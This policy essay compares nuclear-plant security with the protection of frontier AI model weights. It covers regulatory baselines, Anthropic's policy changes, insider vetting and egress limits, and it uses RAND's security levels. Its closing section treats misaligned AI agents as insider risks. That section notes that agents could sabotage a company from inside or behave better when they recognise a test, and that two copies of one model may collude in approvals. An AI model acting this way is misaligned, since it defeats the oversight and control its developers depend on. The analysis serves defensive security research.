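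Governments also tend to treat spying as something they all do. In an example of how a conflict over AI might escalate, Hendrycks and colleagues rank the theft of weights alongside hidden interference with training, below open cyberattacks and well below missile strikes on data centres. They also suggest that states get better at spying on and sabotaging rival AI projects. A government that follows this advice can hardly treat the theft of its own companies' weights as an act of war.

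Delay also weakens the threat of retaliation. The United States learned that it had lost W88 warhead information perhaps 7 to 11 years after the loss. If a theft of weights stayed hidden for that long, the model would be obsolete before the government could respond, and the officials who ordered the theft might have left office. Retaliating quickly on weak evidence risks punishing the wrong country, and a third state might even try to cause that mistake.

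Better monitoring by companies would make the threat of retaliation more credible. If the chance of noticing a theft rose from 30 to 90 percent with nothing else changed, the harm needed to deter it would fall from 13 billion dollars to about 4.4 billion. Reliable records of outgoing data would also help investigators identify the thief, so developers have to contribute to deterrence even though only the state can retaliate.

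Regulators adapting the nuclear rule to weights should keep the 2007 principle of setting the limit by what attackers can do, but drop the exemption for foreign enemies. A design basis threat for weights should hold a developer responsible for stopping attacks up to OC4, including those by states, once the developer has had time to build the protection. For OC5 attacks, it should require developers to take the measures that need no government powers, such as tight egress limits and very few readable copies, and name the agency responsible for each remaining measure. If no agency has accepted responsibility for a measure, officials should treat that part of the threat as undefended.

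## Who sets the baseline when rival companies work across borders

Only a body with authority over every AI developer can set a rule that makes them all responsible for stopping attackers up to a certain strength. Nuclear regulators have that authority over reactors, but AI companies mostly write their own rules, compete with rivals in other countries, and may keep copies of the same weights in several countries.

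### One rule for every reactor

The owner of an American reactor can't get an operating licence until the NRC has approved a plan for defending the site against the attacker described in the design basis threat. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the rule covered 103 reactors at 65 sites in 31 states. When the NRC made that attacker stronger in April 2003, every owner had to write a new plan and carry it out by 29 October 2004. Owners could object to the change, but they had to prepare for the stronger attacker to keep running their reactors.

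The nuclear industry's lobbying group put the cost of the security improvements made after September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site. All the owners had to pay at about the same time, so none gained an advantage over the others. Reactors in countries such as Japan gained no advantage either, because they don't sell electricity in the United States. Gas plants gained a small one, because they sell into the same market and don't have to defend against commando raids.

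This is also why countries can tolerate different baselines. The amended treaty on protecting nuclear material makes each state responsible for protection on its own territory. A weak rule in one country endangers everyone, because stolen uranium can be moved across borders, but it gives operators elsewhere no commercial reason to weaken their own protection.

The NRC still weakened the American threat description after the companies it covered objected. GAO found the agency's process generally logical. Trained staff used a screening tool to judge which weapons and tactics to include, and they consulted the Department of Energy. But the staff then showed their draft to the industry and dropped certain weapons after those meetings. Companies had objected that some were too expensive to defend against and that others were typical of an enemy of the United States, which the 1967 rule leaves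 to the government. NRC officials told the auditors that they made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO nonetheless thought the process created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat.

The NRC's commissioners also left out two weapons that their staff thought attackers could plausibly use. They were judging what a private guard force could reasonably face, but they never set criteria for "reasonable". Officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO accepted that commissioners could make such judgments but wanted a standard that a reviewer could check. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations in its comments on the draft, but said it had already separated its threat analysts from the talks with industry. In its formal reply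 to Congress, the NRC (2006) wrote that review by an objective third party "adds value".

The United States did not have a single baseline for the same material either. *GAO Report*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes two NRC-licensed plants that make fuel for the Navy. Together they had permission to store 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. POGO's director said the plants planned for about half as many attackers as the Department of Energy's weapons sites did, and for attackers with less lethal weapons. She was campaigning for a stricter rule, and the exact figures are secret, but the press reports on the attackers each agency planned for are consistent with her claim.

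Reactor owners helped soften the rule that the regulator imposes on them, but it still has two advantages over a rule that each company writes for itself. Any compromise the industry wins applies to all its members, so no company gains by being the least careful. And because the regulator kept records of what its staff had proposed, auditors with clearance could find the step at which each weapon was removed.

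### Baselines that companies write for themselves

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. Each company chooses which attackers to plan for and can later rewrite its policy.

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to study because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. Other companies may have made similar changes that are harder to see.

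On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote on its ASL-3 security standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and added the exemption for employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put the standard into effect and released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by it. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision".

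Anthropic gave one reason for each of the two kinds of dangerous ability that called for the standard. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards for anyone who uses it) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

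The argument about research is sound within its limits. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a developer can fix a jailbreak, but if a thief publishes the weights, large numbers of people permanently have a model without safeguards. The small number of employees is also less reassuring than it sounds. If 50 people have access to the weights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5 percent. The 50 and the 0.1 percent are invented, and nobody outside the company can supply real figures, since the policy doesn't define the systems in question or give the number of people with access.

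Anthropic may well have been right that it could not yet stop those employees. The NRC's commissioners also cut attackers they thought private guards could not reasonably face. But an NRC licensee that can't defend against the official attacker has to improve its defences or persuade the regulator. Anthropic could change the attacker a week before the standard took effect, with only internal approval. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

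Anthropic also dropped a 2023 promise to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 without a public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The policy's main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

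The February 2026 rewrite went further. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. As a last resort, Anthropic would delete weights it could not protect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision of the February rewrite, replaces this rule with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

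| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
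| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has close competitors and can't tell whether all of them are secure. In that case, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider it.

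Anthropic explained why in a February 2026 post. It said that its tests were too ambiguous to prove to outsiders that a model was dangerous, that the political climate in Washington had moved against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. This counts in its favour, because an openly weaker promise does less harm than one that sounds strong but is easy to meet.

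The company has since done more than the policy requires. Besides delaying the training of its next model, it has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These measures are a real burden on the company, but the same executives can reverse them, and a rival doesn't have to adopt them.

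### Why a company may skip security that it wants

Anthropic calls its difficulty a collective action problem, which an example with two companies can illustrate. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that strong security brings a company a benefit of 2, mainly because nobody steals its models, but takes 1.5 in money and lost speed. If only one company skips security, it gains a lead worth 2 and its rival loses the same amount. Each cell of the table gives company A's result, then company B's.

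| | B is secure | B skips security |
|---|---|---|
| **A is secure** | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.5 and 2 |
| **A skips security** | 2 and −1.5 | 0 and 0 |

If B is secure, A gets 0.5 by being secure too and 2 by skipping security. If B skips, A gets −1.5 by being secure and 0 by skipping. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B, so both skip and get 0, when each would have got 0.5 if both were secure. This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely want better security.

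A common rule solves the problem if a company expects to lose more than it gains by skipping. Suppose a regulator has probability *c* of catching a company that skips, and fines it *F*. The average fine, *c* × *F*, must exceed the 1.5 that a company gains by skipping in either column. The fine must therefore be more than 3 if the regulator catches half of the offenders, and more than 15 if it catches a tenth. The NRC inspects sites and can withhold or revoke a licence, which costs an owner far more than guards and barriers do, so it needs neither a very large fine nor perfect detection.

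Companies could also try to solve the problem with promises. If A promises to stay secure only as long as B does, and B promises the same, then B can't gain a lasting lead by skipping security, because A will soon skip it too and both will fall back to 0. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protection works roughly like this. But each company has to see what the other is doing, and security is among the things companies have most reason to hide. The promise also lapses if a single competitor's protection is in doubt. The Greek news outlet InfoCom reported in December 2026 that Amodei had made a similar argument about voluntary commitments in general, saying that one company backing out would be enough to endanger the public.

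If there is also a foreign company, C, that the rule does not cover, C skips security and takes the lead while A and B obey the rule and each get 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Without any rule, A and B would each get 0. So both have reason to oppose a rule they would have welcomed if C did not exist.

The country might still be better off with the rule, because the example counts only what the companies gain, and a theft of weights mostly harms other people. If each secure company spares the public a harm worth more than 1.5, the rule is worth having despite the lost lead. The companies would still resist it, so the government would have to overrule them or pay them. In this example, even if the government paid the whole cost of security, A and B would only break even.

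How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. According to Mathur, Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at often only a few months, and the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to twelve. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of the lead over a Chinese one. Most of the pressure on an American company to cut corners therefore probably comes from other American companies, which a national rule can cover. The example with C is too pessimistic for modest delays, since Chinese companies would narrow the gap but not take the lead. It is more realistic for protection that slows a company down year after year.

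People draw opposite policy conclusions from the same gap. Donald Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off remote access to data centres from there, so that American companies have a large enough lead to give up some of it to work on safety. His plan would reduce the loss from C's lead, which helps in the example, but it depends on the controls working and gives China's companies no reason to protect their own weights. Some of those companies publish their weights, but a dangerous model that they kept closed could leak as easily as anyone else's.

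Rivals could also agree on a baseline across borders. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include a version of this, in which a developer would have to protect its weights from the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The list of threats would therefore shrink as more parties joined, which does not happen with any nuclear threat description. States would have a reason to join because members could spend less on guarding against each other, but the arrangement depends on members not stealing. Thefts of weights are hard to notice, so a member could cheat for a long time.

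### Copies in several countries

Each country writes its own threat description, but a company can run one model in rented data centres in several countries. Each additional copy gives a thief another chance. If a company has readable copies at 10 sites, each with an independent 2 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each site would have to cut its risk to about 0.2 percent. A nuclear company with 10 sites also faces a higher chance of theft somewhere, but the thieves would get material from only one site, whereas a thief who breaks into one data centre gets the whole model.

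The 18 percent figure assumes that the sites are independent. If they all run the same software, their risks will overlap, and the total could be much closer to 2 percent. The sites may also differ widely in strength. If nine have a risk of 0.5 percent and one has a risk of 10 percent, the total is about 14 percent. Halving the risk at all nine strong sites only reduces the total to 12 percent, while raising the weak site to the standard of the others reduces it to 5 percent. A baseline that applies only within one country therefore works poorly if the weakest site is abroad.

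A reactor is subject to the rules of the country where it stands, which licenses it, inspects it and can shut it down, whoever owns it. The host country has the same kind of power over a data centre as a building, but it usually has no licence it can withhold from the owner of the weights, who may be a customer of one of the data centre's customers.

The developer's own government can regulate the copy through the company. California's law on frontier AI, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to have a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so the duty applies wherever the developer keeps its models. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, and its security duty includes the model's physical infrastructure, so it can apply to servers in Texas. European officials can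 ask for documents about those servers and fine the company, but they need American permission to inspect the physical security on site.

Several governments may therefore have a claim on one copy of the weights. The home government can order its company to make changes, the host government can send in the police, and a government where the company sells can threaten a fine. American law also lets the authorities demand data that an American cloud company holds abroad. These powers aren't sinister in themselves, but the host government may be one of the attackers the developer fears, and it doesn't need to break in if it can order a local operator to give it access. A threat description for a foreign site has to cover this case, which nuclear descriptions can leave out because the state that writes them also hosts the site.

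The United States briefly had a rule that dealt with some of this. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion rule, which put the first US export controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. It also had exceptions for close allies and tied permission for large foreign data centres to security standards. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

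Nothing equivalent seems to have replaced the control on weights. Older American rules still forbid exports that knowingly support certain weapons programmes and military users. But a company that copies its weights to its own servers abroad generally does not appear to need a licence for the weights. In November 2026, Amodei still listed protecting weights among the measures he wanted alongside tighter export controls.

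Nuclear export rules are one model for a replacement. American law allows exports of nuclear material only if the receiving country will protect it adequately, so the supplier sets the standard, although the host still runs the guards. An export licence for weights could likewise allow copies only at sites that meet a named security level and have passed an inspection. This would be easier to enforce than the nuclear rule in one respect, because the company that sends the weights usually keeps control of them and can delete them if the site stops meeting the standard. It would not cover foreign developers, and a strict version might lead some companies to train abroad.

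### What binds developers now

The European rules come closest to asking for a threat description. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Code, each company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do.

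The Code requires every signatory to write something like a design basis threat but leaves most of the contents to the company. It does set a minimum, under which Anthropic would at least have to explain its exclusion of insiders with access to weights. An appendix also lists specific measures, including a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, which could be a start on the accounts that a nuclear inspector would expect. The security commitment does not apply to models weaker than one whose weights anyone can download.

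California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models above a set amount of training computation, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger developers must publish how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. They choose the measures and which attackers to defend against, and must then follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so this law alone would not require a company to report a theft by an intelligence service that hurt no one.

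New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. The short deadline helps the authorities only if the company notices the incident.

California can fine a company up to a million dollars per violation, while the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 30 billion dollars, 3 percent is 900 million. In the two-company example, a fine of a million dollars is almost certainly too small to offset a lead that a company values in billions, even if the state catches every offender. The European maximum might be large enough, but only if officials are likely to find out what the company has skipped.

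Governments can also influence security through what they buy. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft, and to put them into contracts. A government could use such contracts to specify the attacker that companies must defend against, as it does for reactors. But the requirements bind only companies that want the contracts, and perhaps only the systems they sell to the department. They may therefore not cover a company's most capable models, which may still be used only internally.

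Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own rules, but internal controls and audits don't determine how strong an attacker those rules should protect against.

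More rules may follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, including security risks, before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Development could also stop if models' abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safety and security.

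This is much closer to the nuclear arrangement than anything now in force, because a regulator would have something to withhold before the dangerous asset exists. It remains a proposal, and Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days. The debate is partly about whether federal law should replace state law. An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked, would have overridden so much state law that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no bill. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that others think this is too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

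### Four ways to impose a baseline

Mitch and colleagues at RAND propose a law that would have the government review each developer's security plan. They rated this law and three weaker options on how much security each would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well it would limit the burden on industry.

| Option | Who runs it | Security | Compliance | Limits the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
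| Government standards for all high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under an act of Congress | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | An extension of the existing federal scheme for approving cloud services | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | A body of companies and other interested parties | Medium to low | Medium to low | High |
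| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with shared intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't say which option is best. They say the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think the models are and how far they trust the market to prevent harm.

The two-company example helps to explain the ratings. Government standards change what both companies gain by skipping, because regulators could suspend the operations of a company that refused. Authorisation to sell to the government works only if losing federal business costs a company more than the 1.5 it gains by skipping, so it would bind a defence contractor but might not bind a company that sells mostly to consumers. Certification relies on reputation, and an industry body that sets too strict a standard will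 lose its members. Self-regulation does not change the payoffs, although free testing and intelligence from the government could lower the cost of security.

Mitch and colleagues also credit certification with an advantage that GAO's findings support. Companies that write their own standard know what works in practice and may follow it more willingly. The nuclear industry's objections to the NRC's draft probably included some good engineering as well as self-interest. A regulator needs that knowledge but has to get it without letting companies choose which attackers they must defend against. The NRC's later practice of keeping threat analysts out of the talks with industry is a sensible model. Analysts would first describe the attackers who might want the weights. Companies would then comment on the cost and feasibility of stopping them, and officials would decide what to require and publish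 their reasons for leaving out any attacker.

None of the four options covers a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States, and the ratings don't account for such a rival, though the researchers warn that strict rules could harm American competitiveness. This is a reason to start with protections that barely slow developers down. In the example, a rule that leaves C out still leaves A and B no worse off than having no rule if C's lead is worth less than the 0.5 they gain from security. Rules on who may copy weights, a register of copies, and controls on outgoing data would probably slow research much less than sealed buildings, so they would give rivals less of a lead. The most expensive protection, against the strongest states, would have to wait for public money or an agreement that includes the main rivals.

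The single imposed baseline therefore also works for AI weights within one country. An American law covering every domestic developer, and every site where they keep readable copies, would remove most of the current pressure to skimp on security, and a licence for exporting weights could extend the baseline to rented sites abroad. The baseline fails between countries because no regulator can bind a foreign rival, and a leak from that rival would be just as permanent.

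## Protecting an asset that many researchers must use

A security rule for AI companies also has to cover their staff, some of whom need the weights to do their jobs. Nuclear operators, who have the same problem, let few people near the material, check them carefully and avoid leaving anyone alone with it. AI companies can copy the checks, but they can't keep most of their staff away from the models, because the staff use them every day.

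### What a trusted person can do at a nuclear site

An American power reactor has a fenced and guarded protected area, with locked vital areas inside it for the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 73.56, nobody can enter either area without an escort until the operator has verified their identity, looked into their work, credit and criminal history, asked about their reputation and had a psychologist assess them. Afterwards, colleagues and supervisors must report behaviour that worries them. A separate fitness-for-duty programme includes random drug and alcohol tests and limits the working hours of staff whose mistakes could affect safety.

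The Department of Energy goes further for people who handle nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons material. Its Human Reliability Program reviews them every year, with a medical and psychological assessment, a supervisor's report and a security review. Sites also use a two-person rule for the most sensitive work. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to see what the other is doing and recognise a forbidden step.

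| Step | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced and locked areas | Most staff getting near the material | Some jobs require going inside |
| Background checks | Giving access to someone with a false identity, a criminal record or an obvious reason to steal | Spies at the weapons laboratories passed theirs |
| Fitness and reliability reviews | Keeping someone whose health, habits or loyalties have changed | The person may hide the change |
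| Two-person rule | Theft or sabotage by one person alone | The second person may be an accomplice or may not be paying attention |

The number of people with access probably matters more than the quality of the checks on them. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. Among 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft is 63 percent. Checks that halved each person's chance would reduce it to 39 percent, while cutting the group to 20 with the same checks would reduce it to 2 percent. If a theft needed two willing people out of the 20, the chance would be about 0.02 percent, though it would be higher if the same foreign service recruited both. The 0.1 percent is invented, but these measures rank the same at a tenth of that rate.

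The drawback of a small group is that a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to identify and can concentrate on them. RAND's highest security level for weights therefore includes personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material.

### Why research is harder to fence off

Reactor staff mostly follow written procedures, so a supervisor can decide in advance who needs to enter which room. AI research is less predictable. Researchers run models to write code and analyse results, train them further on new data, and sometimes examine their internal workings to find out why they behave as they do. In 2024, RAND found that many workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, gave users full access to the weights. So some researchers needed the weights file itself, at least with the tools they had.

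Researchers also work in many places. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have research staff in more than one country, and people also do AI research in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where physical security is weaker. Hostile states can exploit remote work from the moment of hiring. Gekker and colleagues describe people who apply for IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some run "laptop farms", collections of company computers that somebody elsewhere controls. A nuclear-style identity check, done in person, would stop many of these applicants.

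Government clearances would be much harder to copy, because the United States normally gives them only to its citizens. By one estimate, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. That estimate is based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees, so it doesn't show how many are still Chinese citizens, but the number is clearly large.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute in their draft standard. A company would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would also interview people at the top two levels and their referees. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above would also have to report their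 travel.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it could stop the most capable states. It would still help against fraudulent applicants and disgruntled staff.

### How many people can reach the weights

No frontier developer appears to have published the number of people who can read or copy its weights. The closest figures are caps that RAND recommended in 2024 for its third security level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could copy them.

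Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposed giving people different kinds of access, with the smallest cap on the most dangerous kind.

Companies have some reason to keep the real numbers private. Anthropic removed parts of its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But it shares the full version with all full-time employees, so the omissions don't protect against an insider or anyone who recruits one. An attacker would learn much less from a headcount than from a description of the defences, and a regulator could collect the headcount confidentially.

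### Using a model without holding a copy

Most researchers, like customers, can use a model without direct access to its weights. RAND proposes keeping the weights in a few central places, where employees can't simply make another copy, and letting staff access them only through interfaces that make copying difficult.

| Kind of access | What the user can do | What limits copying | RAND's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
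| Reviewed functions | Run the model, or train it further through fixed operations | Security staff have checked that the functions are hard to abuse | None for running the model; trusted researchers only for training |
| Restricted output | Run any code on the weights | Only a small amount of data can come out | 100 people |
| Isolated room | Work with the weights freely | No outside connections, and no electronic devices in or out | 50 people |
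| Making a copy | Set up the model in a new place | Several people must approve each copy | 20 people |

Reviewed functions need careful design. If one returns even a single weight, a program can call it a trillion times and collect the whole file. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any scoring formula they like, because an engineer could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights. The functions it suggests for further training pass data forward through the whole model and corrections back through it, and return only what comes out at the ends.

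The restricted-output system limits egress for individual researchers. RAND suggests limiting the total output of all users to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, the 1 percent limit allows less than 10 gigabytes a year, but the 50 quotas add up to 600. A single researcher using the full quota would exceed the limit with 12 gigabytes a year.

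The difference matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, since a thief could copy the weights at low precision or take only part of them. On that assumption, one researcher using the full quota would need 100 months to steal a one-terabyte model, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The quota therefore protects well against one dishonest employee but poorly against someone who has taken over the account system. RAND's other example, a server that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year and stays within the limit.

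Requiring approval from several people does the most good when applied to copying the weights. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The US National Security Agency took a similar step after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents. AI Frontiers reports that the agency now requires two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and that it monitors its staff for unusual behaviour.

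Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea more strictly. They would put systems with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", where nobody could write and run code interactively. Every program would have to pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it could run there. Operations on the weights would need two people, at least one of them a custodian from the highest sensitivity level. The tests should also catch programs that would leak weights by accident.

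Controlled interfaces also make misuse easier to stop. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an API key and were running models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights.

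If the contractors had copied the weights, 90 minutes would have made no difference. But the contractors still had weeks of unauthorised use, and Anthropic found out only when someone outside the company pointed it out. People who can use a model without its safeguards may do some of the harm that a thief could do, so a developer has to monitor use as well as copying.

### What developers have adopted, and the cost

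Anthropic has described the most measures that match RAND's advice, including two-person approval for access to weights, although its standard does not cover some insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to securing weights against insiders and criminal groups, while others had made no public security commitments. The companies themselves report these measures and commitments, and outsiders can rarely check whether staff follow the rules.

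Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such controls slow research. RAND's experts agreed far more about the lower security levels than about the higher ones, and the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial. Some experts thought a developer could limit outgoing data with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought such limits would severely harm that work and wouldn't stop a thief.

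The staff time needed for a nuclear-style two-person rule depends on what requires approval. If 300 researchers each need a colleague's approval once a day to use a model, and each approval takes ten minutes, reviewing takes 50 hours a day. That is more than six full-time jobs, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. If the company requires approval only for copies and makes five a week, even an hour of review per copy by each of three people takes only 15 hours a week. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the rule is practical for copying but would take up a lot of staff time if applied to everyday use.

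The strictest designs hinder research more. The draft SL5 standard requires each weight enclave to stay inside a single building, and anything too large for the enclave's outgoing data limit must be moved to another enclave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. The ban on interactive coding would also hurt researchers who explore a model's internals by running one small experiment after another. RAND's isolated room would suit them better, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

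Employees can also leave if the rules become too unpleasant. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup. Nevo replied that strict isolation would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. His answer is convincing as long as good interfaces exist. Until a company builds them, it must choose between letting too many people reach the weights and stopping useful research.

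### The knowledge outside the file

A developer could do all this and still lose the know-how needed to build its next model. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, most of which also apply to weights. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation and learning it from former employees. The 20 experts who took part were most worried about methods that work through people, and rated leaks through former employees as feasible even for amateurs.

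Former employees are a particular problem because researchers move between rival companies and take what they know with them. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, voids most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen documents or trade secrets, but it is hard to prove that an idea came from a former employer.

Stolen weights are one finished model, whereas someone with chips, data and engineers can use stolen know-how, such as a training method, for several generations of models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A company that had stolen the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Terrorists would therefore probably gain more from weights, while a rival state with its own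 AI industry might gain more from know-how. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. It adapts its five security levels to know-how, and each higher level affects staff more.

| Level | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
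| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Strict rules on foreign travel, duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays so that others can notice anything odd while a person is away |
| 5 | Nobody in more than one of the top compartments, no remote work on the protected know-how, and on-site living quarters |

The highest security level sounds more like Los Alamos than a software company, and it is hard to combine with AI research because researchers often need to bring together ideas from several areas. RAND says a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. That seems a sensible compromise, since the weights are easier to guard, but a capable rival could ignore them and recruit the people who know how to make better ones.

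### AI agents with staff access

Companies increasingly give AI agents access that used to belong to employees. RAND notes that a coding assistant able to read a company's whole codebase may show researchers material from compartments they aren't allowed to see. A misaligned agent can also cause harm by pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insider is somebody with authorised access who uses it to do harm, deliberately or not, and that an AI agent can meet this description. The paper covers US government agencies and contractors, whose insider programmes mostly define an insider as a person. The same gap could exist at an AI company that vets its staff but not its agents.

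They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, which goes too far. They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, which don't prove that models will act the same way in use. A company can also put an agent through thousands of staged temptations before giving it access, which it can't do with a job applicant, though an agent might behave better when it recognises a test. The two-person rule is weaker with agents. If two people each have an independent 1 percent chance of approving a theft, the chance that both do is 0.01 percent. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so the chance could stay close to 1 percent. The second approver should therefore be a person, or at least a different model.

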